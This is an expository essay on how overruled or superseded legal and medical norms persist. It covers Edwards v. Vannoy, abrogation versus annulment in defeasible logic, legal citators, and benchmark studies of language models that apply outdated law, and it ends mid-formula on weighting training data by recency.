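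Thedrick Edwards's case tested the watershed exception. A Louisiana jury convicted him in 2007 of armed robbery, kidnapping and rape, by votes of 11 to 1 on some counts and 10 to 2 on others. Louisiana allowed non-unanimous verdicts, as the Supreme Court had permitted states to do since *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972). Edwards's conviction became final in 2011. In 2020, while his petition was pending at the Supreme Court, the Justices repudiated *Apodaca* in *Ramos v. Louisiana* and required unanimous juries for serious crimes. A year later, in *Edwards v. Vannoy*, they voted six to three not to apply *Ramos* to him.

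Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion, also on FindLaw, rests mainly on finality. Louisiana and Oregon had relied on *Apodaca* for decades of convictions, and they would have had to retry people years after the crimes. He added that the Court had never found a rule that met the watershed exception in the 32 years since *Teague*, and he declared the exception "moribund". Justice Elena Kagan objected that no party had asked the Court to end it. Rules about what the state may punish at all still apply to final convictions, according to publicdefenders.us. The decision affected up to 1,500 Louisiana prisoners, according to a Nola.com figure repeated in the ABA Journal's *Requirement for jury unanimity in serious cases isn't retroactive, Supreme Court rules*.

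Evangelisto Ramos had also been convicted by 10 votes to 2, but his appeal was still open, so he benefited from the new rule and Edwards did not. This difference is hard to defend as fair to the two prisoners, but easier to defend as a way of limiting the disruption from overruling a precedent. Scalia's worry from *Harper* looks well founded here, because Justice Neil Gorsuch, in his lead opinion in *Ramos*, had played down the states' reliance on *Apodaca* partly by predicting that old convictions would survive. States can still apply the new rule to final convictions. Oregon's highest court did so in 2022, while Louisiana's declined to.

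### Abrogation and annulment

*Changing Legal Systems*, a two-part 2008 paper by Governatori and Rotolo, logicians who study law, distinguishes two ways to end a norm. Abrogation ends the norm from some date on, and its earlier effects can stand. Annulment cancels the norm together with its past effects, as if it had never held. Lawyers trained in Roman law say that abrogation works *ex nunc* ("from now") and annulment *ex tunc* ("from then"). Typically, a legislature abrogates its own earlier statute, while a constitutional court annuls a statute that conflicts with the constitution.

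Suppose a town adopts a rule in 2000 that anyone who registers a well gains a permanent right to draw water from it. Ana registers a well in 2005. The rule ends in 2010, and Ben registers a well in 2012.

| Question | Rule abrogated in 2010 | Rule annulled in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Ana gain the right in 2005, by the law as it stood in 2005? | Yes | Yes |
| Did Ana gain the right in 2005, by the law as it has stood since 2010? | Yes | No |
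| Does Ana have the right in 2012? | Yes | No |
| Does Ben gain the right in 2012? | No | No |

Ben's case has the same outcome under either operation, so a test limited to new wells would not show which one the town had used. The two questions about 2005 can have different answers even though they concern the same woman and the same well. A logic needs two timelines to distinguish them. The inner timeline covers the dates on which a rule is in force and its effects hold. The outer timeline covers the successive versions of the legal system and determines which version a judge consults. An annulment in 2010 changes what the 2010 version implies about 2005 but leaves the 2005 version unchanged, so officials who let Ana draw water that year were following the law as it then was.

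In the second part of their paper, Governatori and Rotolo write a rule with a date for each timeline. If *r* is the town's rule, the entries that end it are

abrogation: (r : ⊥)^(2010, pers) @ (2010, pers)

annulment: (r : ∅)^(2000, pers) @ (2010, pers)

The date before the @ sign is the inner date, when the change takes effect. The date after it is the outer date, which identifies the version where the change first appears. "Pers" (persistent) means that the change continues to hold afterwards. ⊥ stands for a void rule, which is still in the system but no longer produces any conclusion. ∅ stands for an empty rule, which has no content for those dates. Under the abrogation, a judge who uses the 2010 version to look up 2005 still finds the rule in effect, derives Ana's right, and carries it forward.

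Annulment takes more work, because other things may depend on the right. Perhaps the town gave Ana a brewing licence in 2007 because she had her own water. Cancelling the rule should cancel the licence too, unless she also qualified for it in some other way. Governatori and Rotolo handle this by marking and blocking every conclusion that depends on the annulled rule, except those with independent support. *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, an earlier paper by Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, describes the result as a fork. One chain of versions keeps the history as people lived it, and another keeps the history as rewritten by the retroactive change.

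Real law does not always fit the table's categories. Governatori and Rotolo give the example of a family that qualifies as needy because it earns under 5,000 euros, and so gets a free council house. A later law lowers the limit to 3,000 euros and offers needy families medical aid. If the legislature abrogates the old definition retroactively, a court might let the family keep the house but stop it from using its old status to claim the medical aid. Jurists accept that an abrogation may block some past effects, but one that blocked all of them would be an annulment.

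The choice between abrogating and annulling a law can determine whether a prosecution is still possible. Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision*, discuss an Italian act of July 2008 that suspended criminal proceedings against the Prime Minister during his term. The suspension also stopped the time limit for prosecution from running. They imagine a Prime Minister accused of taking bribes at the start of 2006, with the act ending at the start of 2011. If parliament abrogates the act, two and a half years have counted towards the limit, but if the constitutional court annuls it, five years have. Annulment may therefore make the prosecution too late, which would help the accused even though the annulled act had protected him.

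American overruling does not fully match either operation. The Montana court in effect abrogated *Doney*. *Harper* brings an overruling close to annulment for anyone with an open case, but *Edwards* prevents that effect for most final convictions. Even in civil cases, limits on a claimant's right to sue protect much of the past. Beswick's *Retroactive Adjudication* discusses these limits, which include an earlier judgment between the same parties, time limits, and the claimant's own delay. Blackstone's idea that the overruled decision was never law may describe how judges reason, but it does not describe what happens to most people who lived under the decision.

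### Why belief revision fits badly

It may seem that ending a norm is just a matter of crossing a sentence off a list. Belief revision, the branch of logic that studies how a reasoner should change its beliefs, began partly with that idea. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson worked on changes to legal codes before they joined Peter Gärdenfors in 1985 to produce the standard theory, known as AGM after their initials. The theory represents what a reasoner believes as a set K that contains everything following logically from it. Contraction, K − p, gives up p. Expansion, K + p, adds it. To revise by p, the reasoner first gives up the opposite of p and then adds p:

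K ∗ p = (K − ¬p) + p

Governatori and Rotolo's first objection to AGM is that it works on conclusions, whereas legislatures and courts change rules. Suppose A leads to B, B leads to C, and A also leads directly to C. Annulling the rule from A to B should remove B and leave C, which still follows from A. Removing B and everything that follows from it would remove C too. The problem is worse in their tax example, where correcting a fact about one person changes the law. Under a rule that high earners pay the top rate, Nino, a high earner, must pay it. If we remove the belief that Nino is a high earner but keep the conclusion about his tax, rebuilding the law from what is left produces a rule that the top rate applies whatever a person earns.

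An alternative called base revision works on the rules themselves. Deleting a rule models annulment fairly well, because whatever depended only on that rule disappears with it. It fails to model abrogation for the same reason, since Ana would lose her water right. The logician could restore her right by hand, but retroactive changes would still be a problem. The obvious procedure of undoing every change since the date in question, making the new change, and redoing the others yields two different systems for the same date, the one people actually had and the corrected one. A theory without an outer timeline cannot represent both.

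The objection turned out to be too broad. Governatori and Rotolo (2010) repeated it in the journal version of their paper, but in the same year Rotolo (2010) found in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic* that, under some restrictions, base revision can capture significant aspects of annulment and abrogation. Tamargo and colleagues went further by attaching time intervals to the sentences being revised. If a norm runs from 2001 to 2008 and the legislature adds a conflicting one from 2006, their method shortens the old norm to 2001–2005 instead of deleting it. The problem was therefore less belief revision itself than the lack of dates. A method for correcting a language model has the same problem if it only replaces one present-day answer with another, because it keeps no record that the old answer was right for 2005.

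### How lawyers find out

A judge who reads a decision from 1935 needs some way to learn what later courts did to it. In the 1870s Frank Shepard, an Illinois publisher's salesman, began selling gummed slips that lawyers could paste into their volumes beside the affected cases. His index became *Shepard's*, the best-known citator, which LexisNexis now runs. Its main rivals are KeyCite, on the research service Westlaw, and BCite, from Bloomberg Law. Legal editors read new decisions, classify how each one affects the cases it cites, and attach coloured signals that range from a mild caution to a warning that a case is no longer good law. These signals are not part of the opinions, so a person or a language model that has only the text of an old opinion gets no warning.

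Citators make mistakes. Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, tested three of them, *Shepard's*, KeyCite and BCite, on 73 decisions that one federal appeals court published in January 1984, according to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis*. He read the later opinions behind 357 citations of those decisions that at least one citator had labelled negative. In results published in 2018, he found that *Shepard's* and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds. Jotwell reports that all three agreed the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357.

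These figures include mild criticism and distinguishing, where editors can reasonably disagree, so they don't mean that a third of overrulings escape notice. Hellyer did, however, find examples of the most serious errors in all three products. His method could also understate the problem, because his sample left out any negative treatment that every citator missed. The wording of the labels may matter a little, since *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) found that a citator with a fixed hierarchy of descriptions appeared marginally more accurate than one without.

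The companies have had years to improve their products since then, but the newest comparison comes from LexisNexis, which sells *Shepard's*. It reported in June 2026 that *Shepard's* gave some signal to 98.7% of 1,000 cases, while KeyCite left 77.3% without a flag. Most of that gap seems to exist because *Shepard's* is designed to mark positive treatment too. LexisNexis also found that the two products identify cases that are no longer good law at similar rates. Researchers have also begun testing whether language models can do the classifying.

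### Old law that stays in use

Even a perfect citator would not stop judges from repeating old law. In 1957 the Supreme Court wrote that a judge should not throw out a lawsuit at the start unless the plaintiff could prove "no set of facts" that would win it. The Court retired that phrase in 2007, but some trial judges kept quoting it as the test for years. The frequency of such mistakes is hard to estimate because they are found only when somebody checks the citation. Courts also sometimes keep an old approach knowingly. Before deciding *Harper*, the US Supreme Court had sent the pension case back to Virginia once, with instructions to reconsider it in light of a newer decision on retroactivity. Virginia's highest court reaffirmed its earlier ruling "in all respects".

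Decisions that rested on an overruled one are harder to track. *Apodaca* has no authority today, but people remain in prison on verdicts that were valid only because of *Apodaca*. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled a 1984 decision that had told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that past rulings upholding particular agency actions on that basis would keep their force as precedents. This is a sensible way to protect people who relied on those rulings, but it leaves in force many interpretations that judges reached by a method they may no longer use.

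A citator that records only what later courts have said about a case won't show this kind of dependence. *Wiener*, the 1958 decision that borrowed its reasoning from *Humphrey's*, may carry no warning until a court discusses how *Slaughter* affects it. In 2018, Westlaw tried to fill this gap by adding an orange symbol for cases that may be at risk because they rely on an overruled one. The symbol is a prompt to read further, since a decision may have other grounds that survive, as Ana's brewing licence might.

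Slavery cases are a disturbing example of old law that survives. The Citing Slavery Project, founded by the legal historian Justin Simard at Michigan State University, collects American decisions in disputes over enslaved people and later decisions that cite them. Simard found that judges in this century still cite such cases as good law on contracts, property, evidence and procedure, mostly without mentioning that the dispute concerned a person whom the law treated as property.

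Most cases involving enslaved people were never overruled. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, but a court that had applied ordinary warranty law to the sale of a human being had also stated a rule about warranties, and later courts had no reason to reject that rule. Citators therefore have no overruling to flag. Some of these rules are sound whatever was sold, but a judge who cites a case without looking at its facts can't know whether slavery shaped the reasoning. Since 2021, the *Bluebook*, the main American guide to legal citation, has included an instruction to add a short note, such as "enslaved party", when citing such a case. The note gives readers some information about who was involved, but it doesn't change the precedent's authority.

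## How often language models apply law that is no longer in force

Language models sometimes rely on outdated law, as some trial judges did when they kept quoting a legal test for years after the Supreme Court had retired it. The models also sometimes apply today's rule to events that an older rule still governs. Researchers usually measure these errors by asking questions whose answers changed when the law did, then checking which version of the law the model used.

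Such tests measure failure rates on difficult cases, because the researchers chose points where the law had changed, and most rules stay the same from one year to the next. They don't measure how often a tenant or a lawyer who asks a chatbot an ordinary question gets outdated law. The figures also date quickly, and none of the studies discussed here tested a model released in the autumn of 2026.

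### The old rule applied to new facts

On February 10, 2025, a German tenant receives notice to leave. He can't find another flat, so ten days later he emails his landlord an objection on grounds of hardship. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it was not a signed letter. That was the law until January 1, 2025, when the German Civil Code began accepting objections in "text form", which includes email.

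*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) includes this case among its 312 questions about German statutes. A language model drafted 697 questions from successive versions of the same provisions. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer rejected more than half of the drafts, sometimes because the amendment made no difference to the answer. Of the questions they kept, 115 depend on amendments that took effect after November 1, 2024, too late to appear in the training data of the two models tested on them, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Another model graded the answers, and its grades agreed closely with those of a legal expert who checked 192 of them.

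Without outside sources, GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score around half. The lower scores suggest that the models were applying the old rule, which by design gives the wrong answer to these questions. Neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any answer. Claude declined to answer 22 times, but GPT-5.1 never did.

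The test may be somewhat harsher than ordinary use, because the prompt told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided, even when the researchers provided none. Still, it is not surprising that a model gives the old rule when the new one postdates its training. Answers to these questions are therefore little evidence of whether a model can give up a norm once it has learned both the norm and its replacement.

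### The current rule applied to old facts

Prior and colleagues also wrote 197 questions that must be answered under an older version of the law. In one, a police officer stops a driver on March 3, 2017, suspects the driver is drunk and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful then, but an amendment that took effect on August 24, 2017 lets the police order such samples themselves, so anyone who applies the current text will conclude that the officer acted lawfully. The date is the only clue in the question that the older law applies.

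GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, all released in late 2025, answered these questions. Without sources, they reached the right conclusion on 50%, 35% and 37%, respectively, of the 113 questions that depend on a single provision. They got full marks for applying the correct version of the provision on 35%, 15% and 12%.

Some of these errors probably occur because models can't reproduce the older text accurately. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to recite articles of Chinese law as they stood in a given year, using 13 amendment versions from 2000 to 2025. Every model did better on versions from 2021 and 2022 than on earlier or later ones. Fan and colleagues place those two years near the end of the models' training data.

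Ignorance explains much less of what Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, found. China's Civil Code took effect in 2021 and replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, inheritance and other subjects. Courts still apply the old statutes to many earlier events, such as a loan guarantee signed in 2016. Huang and colleagues collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half citing the old statutes and half the Code. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from a sample of these cases, left out the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied. The score for a case was

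score = (provisions cited in the correct version) / (provisions cited by the model, the court or both)

All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the new Code and below 25% on cases under the old statutes. After weighting, 69% to 94% of each model's errors came from citing the Code where an older statute governed, and at most 14% came from the opposite error. Among the newest models tested, GPT-5.4 scored 24% on old-law cases at its high reasoning setting, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 3% at every setting.

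The same models did well when Huang and colleagues tested them directly on the law. They correctly identified whether a provision came from the Code or the earlier statute in 88% to 100% of 50 questions, and they answered more than 80% of 16 questions about which law applies to events before the change. A short reminder to consider when the events took place and whether the law was retroactive raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from about 14% to about 50% and GPT-5.4's from 24% to 42%, although the reminder gave no rule for choosing between versions. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only to between 10% and 13%. Extra reasoning without the reminder rarely helped much, and it reduced one small model's score from 29% to 2%.

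So the models largely knew the old statutes and the rules about timing, but often failed to use them unless something in the prompt drew attention to the dates. They answered as if the Code had annulled the old statutes from the beginning, when it had only abrogated them. A model can therefore fail to apply an old norm even to the past events it still governs.

The scores probably overstate the practical harm. Huang and colleagues scored citations rather than outcomes, and because the Code kept much of the earlier law, a model that cites the wrong version may still reach the right result. But neither fact can explain why the errors are so heavily skewed in one direction.

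Prior and colleagues were more cautious about recency bias, the tendency to prefer newer law even when an older version governs. They divided their historical questions at October 30, 2014, and the models did slightly better on the later ones. The difference was statistically significant only when the models used web search, so the researchers describe their evidence for a bias in the models themselves as mixed. Their test is also indirect because it compares older superseded law with more recent superseded law. Huang and colleagues counted how often a model substituted current law for old law, which is better evidence of such a bias, though it concerns one large reform in one country.

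### Supplying the version in force on the right date

Developers often use retrieval-augmented generation to make up for a model's missing or outdated knowledge. Software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, and the model answers from them. A developer can then keep a legal assistant up to date by changing the collection, without retraining the model.

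An ordinary search that ranks passages by similarity of meaning can't reliably find the right version of a statute, because successive versions often differ by a single figure. Article 219 of the French tax code, for example, sets the standard rate of corporate income tax. The rate fell from 33⅓% in 2018 to 31%, 28%, 26.5% and then 25% in 2022, while the article kept the same number.

Prior and colleagues filtered by date before searching. Their system extracts the date of the events from the question and discards every version of a provision that was not in force then. The model names the statute that seems relevant. The system then either finds the six closest passages in what remains or shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it pick. It puts the full text of the chosen provisions into the prompt. The two ways of choosing provisions performed about equally well on the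 post-cutoff questions. On a subset of questions, removing the date filter substantially lowered accuracy.

The table gives the share of questions on which each model reached the right conclusion. The last column uses the table-of-contents method.

| Model | Law needed | No sources | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Amended after training | 40% | 47% | 83% |
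| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Amended after training | 24% | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | Older version | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version | 35% | 64% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older version | 37% | 40% | 44% |

The gains were large for four of the five models, but even with filtered statutes, no model got full marks for its reasoning on much more than half of the questions. Some models did even worse on questions that needed several provisions. GPT-5.2, for example, reached the right conclusion on 62% of these with the table-of-contents method.

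Web search was a less dependable remedy. On the historical questions, models with web access scored 0.20 to 0.24 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the events took place before the end of October 2014. Search engines tend to favour recent pages, so a search for an old rule may well return the current one. Fan and colleagues found that search agents rarely include a date in their queries, which makes this worse. They trained a small model to include dates and gave it every historical version of 16 Chinese statutes. It beat the other systems by 57.7% to 80.3% on their measure of consistency over time.

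Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 209 questions about past French tax rules. The models gave the right article and figure 3.0% of the time from memory, 2.7% when they received the current text of the right article, and 98.3% when a search system filtered by date and supplied the versions then in force.

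The first two figures are low largely because of how the authors chose the questions, as they acknowledge. They dropped any question that a model answered correctly from memory in one of four attempts. They also dropped questions whose answer still appeared in the current text, with one exception, so a model reading only that text had almost no chance of answering correctly. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that all eleven models could read the correct figure once they had the correct version. The conditions were favourable, though, since every question stated its date and most also gave the article number.

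Finding the right version can be much harder in practice. A law may take effect some time after publication, or apply to events before it was passed. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) notes that legal databases often keep only one date for each provision, as if every law took effect on the day it was officially recorded. To handle delayed and retroactive laws, a system needs something like the two timelines that Governatori and Rotolo used to separate annulment from abrogation.

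A court can also change what a statute means without changing its text. The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in *Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, but a filter that tracks amendments to the FTC's founding statute would return the same limits on dismissing commissioners for the day before and the day after. To answer correctly for the later date, a model would also need the *Slaughter* decision and would need to recognise that it overruled the earlier case.

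### Reading an overruling

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five language models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases, each made up of an overruling decision and the case it overruled. They included only overrulings that a majority had explicitly announced. The models date from mid-2025, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best.

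In the first task, a model received an overruling decision, typically more than 17,000 words long, and had to name every case that the decision overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%, while none of the other three models exceeded 34%. Models sometimes named only one of two overruled cases or picked a case that the opinion merely mentioned, and one answered that a 1914 decision had overruled a 1925 case.

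The second task named both cases, and the models had to say whether the later one had overruled the earlier. The correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 got 75% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 42%, mainly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. In the third task, the models had to say whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible. Both scored 100%, but a model could do that by comparing the years or by always answering no.

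Accuracy on the first task was lower for older overruling decisions. GPT-5 succeeded on 82% of decisions from 1954 onwards, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those from 1810 to 1881. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less, from 75% to 72% and then 65%. The earliest group has only 17 pairs, so the gap between the two models there is only five cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to training data dominated by modern legal writing, which leaves models less able to follow the language and citation habits of the nineteenth century. The models may also have learned some of the famous modern overrulings in training, and so did not have to find them in the text.

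All of this measures reading more than retained belief. The models had the overruling opinion in front of them, so a wrong answer means they missed or misread something in it, not that they would treat the overruled case as good law when a client asked for advice. To test that, a researcher would have to pose a problem the overruled case once governed, without mentioning either decision. Zhang and colleagues did not do this. Prior and colleagues did something similar with statutes but left legal systems based on precedent to future research.

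How well models read court opinions still matters, because developers want to use them to build citators. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2025) gave models passages in which later courts discussed earlier decisions and asked them to classify the treatment. They used 239 of the citations from Paul Hellyer's study of commercial citators. With five broad categories, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best and was right 79% of the time, but a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have been right about 65% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 21 of the 30 citations where the earlier case had lost its force. With more detailed labels, GPT-5-mini did best, at 68%.

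The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court decisions, is trying to build a free citator with language models. Gao's *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* describes how the project began with a narrower question, whether one Supreme Court opinion overrules another. The project gave the models, none newer than early 2025, the six sentences on either side of each citation. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more than 90% of the overrulings, but at least a fifth of the overrulings it reported had not happened. Mistral Large was the only model that was right more than 80% of the time when it reported an overruling. About 15% of the roughly 1,000 records in the test were real overrulings. Overrulings are far rarer among ordinary citations, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the reported overrulings in actual use.

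Newer models would very likely do better on these tests, but even a model that read perfectly could report an overruling only if it appeared in the text the model received.

### When the supplied text is wrong

Retrieval works only if a model gives the supplied text priority over its own memory. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested what happens when that text is false. They built 1,127 multiple-choice questions from pairs of European Union acts, covering seven ways one act can affect another, such as repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. Models answered first from memory, then with the true texts, and then with texts that another model had falsified by changing, for example, dates, the scope of a rule or the relation between two provisions.

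One question concerns the rules for catching saithe and herring on December 30, 1983. A new regulation had replaced the earlier rules for saithe, while herring remained under a different regulation. The falsified text added the word "uniform" to the new regulation's title, stated that the regulation applied to all fishing voyages, and moved the herring provisions elsewhere. A reader would easily conclude, wrongly, that the new regulation covered both fish, although the text did not state this directly.

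Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of the questions correctly from memory, 97.5% with the true texts and 14.0% with the falsified ones. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 62.6%, 92.5% and 13.4% under the same conditions. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the false texts led both models towards wrong answers. Falsifying a fifth of the text cut the smaller GPT-OSS 20B's score to about 36%, from 88% with true texts. The prompt warned the models that some details might be incomplete or misleading.

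Molfetta and colleagues see this as excessive deference to anything that looks authoritative, and they found it more severe in some larger models. That seems a little harsh, since the falsifications were meant to mislead a careful reader and few lawyers know the rules on herring well enough to spot a forged clause from memory. But the models had often answered correctly before they read the false text. GPT-OSS 120B switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on at least 49% of the questions after reading it, and lucky first guesses can explain only some of those switches.

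A similar tendency to follow supplied text lets a model set aside an outdated rule when it is given the current one. Among the models tested here, which are from 2024 and 2025, the better ones were almost as easy to mislead with false texts as to correct with true ones. A developer who relies on retrieval therefore depends heavily on the quality of the texts in the collection.

Many legal databases have gaps, though few contain deliberate forgeries. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied gaps using internet technical standards, whose publisher keeps a reliable index of which document replaced which. They wrote 48 answers that each cited a replaced standard and asked four models to check them. The models saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new document. When the models were also given a correct line from the index about the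 cited document, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors.

Shah and colleagues then removed half of the replacements from the index, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each model caught.

| Checking model | Documents alone | Documents and faulty index | Same, with a warning that the index is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
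| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every model did worse with the faulty index than with no index, and the models usually didn't comment on the errors they missed. Changing the entry from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not help them catch the errors they had caught without the index. A warning helped three models, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated without replacing. The models seem to have gone back to ignoring the index when they should have weighed it against the documents.

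The experiment is small and covers only the replacement of whole documents, but legal citators carry the same risk. If a citator has no warning yet for *Wiener*, which relied on *Humphrey's*, a model that takes the missing warning to mean the case is still good law would not flag it, even if the prompt also included the text of *Slaughter*.

Shah and colleagues also found more encouraging results for dates before each replacement, when citing the older standard was correct. Given only the documents, three of the models raised no objection about validity on any of the 48 answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 objected to three. These models could compare dates well when asked directly which document applied on a given day. The models that Huang and colleagues tested had to notice from the facts of a dispute that the date mattered.

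### What remains in the model

Putting the right version of a statute in the prompt corrects many answers. GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 83% of the questions about recent German amendments with the statutes in its prompt, and on 40% without them. But retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the old rule is still available to it. Retrieval therefore suppresses a norm without removing it, and does so even more weakly than training might, because the old answer can return whenever the search fails or nobody runs one.

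With a collection that keeps every version of the law and its dates, a model can answer a question about 2017 as well as one about today. Together, the model and the collection come close to the loss of authority that law aims for. But the dates come from the collection, and the model does not retain them for other work. A collection that holds only current law does not help with questions about earlier law, as the French tax questions show.

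The risk is greatest when nobody recognises that a task involves law. Suppose a landlord asks a model to tidy up a standard letter telling tenants how to object to a notice. The model might add that objections must arrive as a signed letter, which was correct in 2024. Because the landlord has not asked a legal question, the software may never search the statutes. All of these studies tested models with questions about the law or the status of a document, and none measured how often models add old rules to work of this kind. To reduce that risk, a developer would have to change what the model has learned, starting with its training data.

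## Why training data preserves old norms, and the effect of weighting or dating it

A language model learns a rule from the documents that state it, and few of those documents record when the rule stopped applying. When a court overrules a precedent, new documents are added to the training data but the old ones remain, and the old ones may far outnumber the new for years.

### How frequency favours a rule

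Suppose a sentence in the corpus begins "The President may dismiss an FTC commissioner". In some documents it continues "only for cause", the rule under *Humphrey's Executor*, and in others "at will", the rule since June 2026. Let n_old and n_new be the numbers of documents of each kind, and let p be the probability the model gives to "at will". If these are the only two continuations, the sentence contributes

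L(p) = −n_new log p − n_old log(1 − p)

to the training loss. This is smallest at p = n_new / (n_new + n_old). The model therefore does best by copying the proportions in the corpus, and it makes no difference which documents came later.

Suppose 100 documents a year state an old rule for 90 years. A court then overrules it, and 100 documents from the last few months state the new rule. About 1% of the 9,100 documents then state the new rule. If people kept writing 100 documents a year, all stating the new rule, those documents would take about 90 years to match the old ones in number. Until then, a model that always gave its most likely answer would state the old rule every time.

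In real training, repetition isn't the only influence on what a model learns. A famous overruling prompts a lot of commentary, and a document that explains the change teaches a model more than one that only states the new rule. A model can also pick up clues from the surrounding text, such as a mention of the year. But models still tend to follow whatever the corpus repeats most.

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, used the term "averaging" for one effect of training on text from different periods. A model trained on some articles in which LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and others in which he plays for the Lakers may end up with little confidence in either answer. They also described the opposite problem, that a model may never properly learn a fact that held only during a thinly documented period. This can happen because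 the web keeps growing, so a corpus usually contains more recent documents than old ones.

Frequency therefore does not inherently favour old norms. It favours an old rule just after a change, when little text states the new one. Many years later, it may favour the new rule so heavily that the model also applies it to events that predate it. This could be part of the reason models cited China's Civil Code for events that older statutes governed. This explanation is hard to check because most developers do not disclose their training data.

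### Medical advice that has changed

Medicine offers a good test, because professional bodies revise their advice often and date each revision. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) uses questions written from the reviews of Cochrane, an international organisation that pools the results of medical trials. For 512 of the questions, Cochrane's reviewers had changed their conclusion. In 2011, for example, they found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2019 they concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

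Eight models, released between August 2023 and January 2025, had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Between 32% and 41% of each model's answers matched the outdated conclusion, while random guessing would match it about a third of the time. Six of the eight models scored higher when graded against the old conclusions than against the new ones, by at most 4.8 points out of 100, while Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher against the new ones. The models scored poorly against both versions, so these results are weak evidence of a bias toward the old one.

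Vladika and colleagues found better evidence about the cause in the training corpus of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish their data. They searched the corpus for the title of every review and found that earlier reviews generally appeared more often, with the average count falling almost steadily from one publication year to the next. Older findings have had longer to spread through other papers, news reports and websites. The counts confirm that the imbalance exists, but they do not show that it caused any particular outdated answer.

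In another test, all 14 models chose current medical advice more often than outdated advice (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*). The test used 721 multiple-choice questions based on successive versions of clinical guidelines. Each question offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the outdated advice 15% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, chose them 55% and 25% of the time.

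Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at each model's knowledge cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training data, which fits the frequency explanation. A guideline published a year before the cutoff is in the corpus, but few people have had time to cite it.

The other main result was that when the models were asked what an older guideline had recommended, and were told its year, they were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines. If older advice always had more text behind it, the models should have recalled it better. One possible reason is that some of the "current" guidelines date from as early as 2008, so by now more may have been written about them than about the versions they replaced. A hospital reviewing a treatment decision from 2012 needs the guideline that applied then,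 and these models would often get it wrong. Giving them search tools helped only a little, and sometimes made them worse.

Supplying the new guideline does not fully solve the problem either. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for the current recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised 98.0% of the 1,709 revisions but carried only 77.9% of them fully into its answers. Qwen3-4B, a small model, recognised 90.8% and fully carried over 58.5%.

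Old norms explain little of that gap. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept outdated content. More often, the model left out a detail or condition, or got the strength of a recommendation wrong. The prompt also contained the old recommendation, so the model could have copied outdated content from there rather than recalled it from training. Instructing the model to prioritize the revised evidence lowered the share of answers with outdated content to 4.3%.

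### Giving recent documents more weight

If old documents outvote new ones, a developer can reduce their votes. The weighted form of the training loss is

L_w(θ) = −Σ_d w_d Σₜ log p_θ(x_d,ₜ | x_d,₁, …, x_d,ₜ₋₁), with w_d = 2^(−a_d / h)

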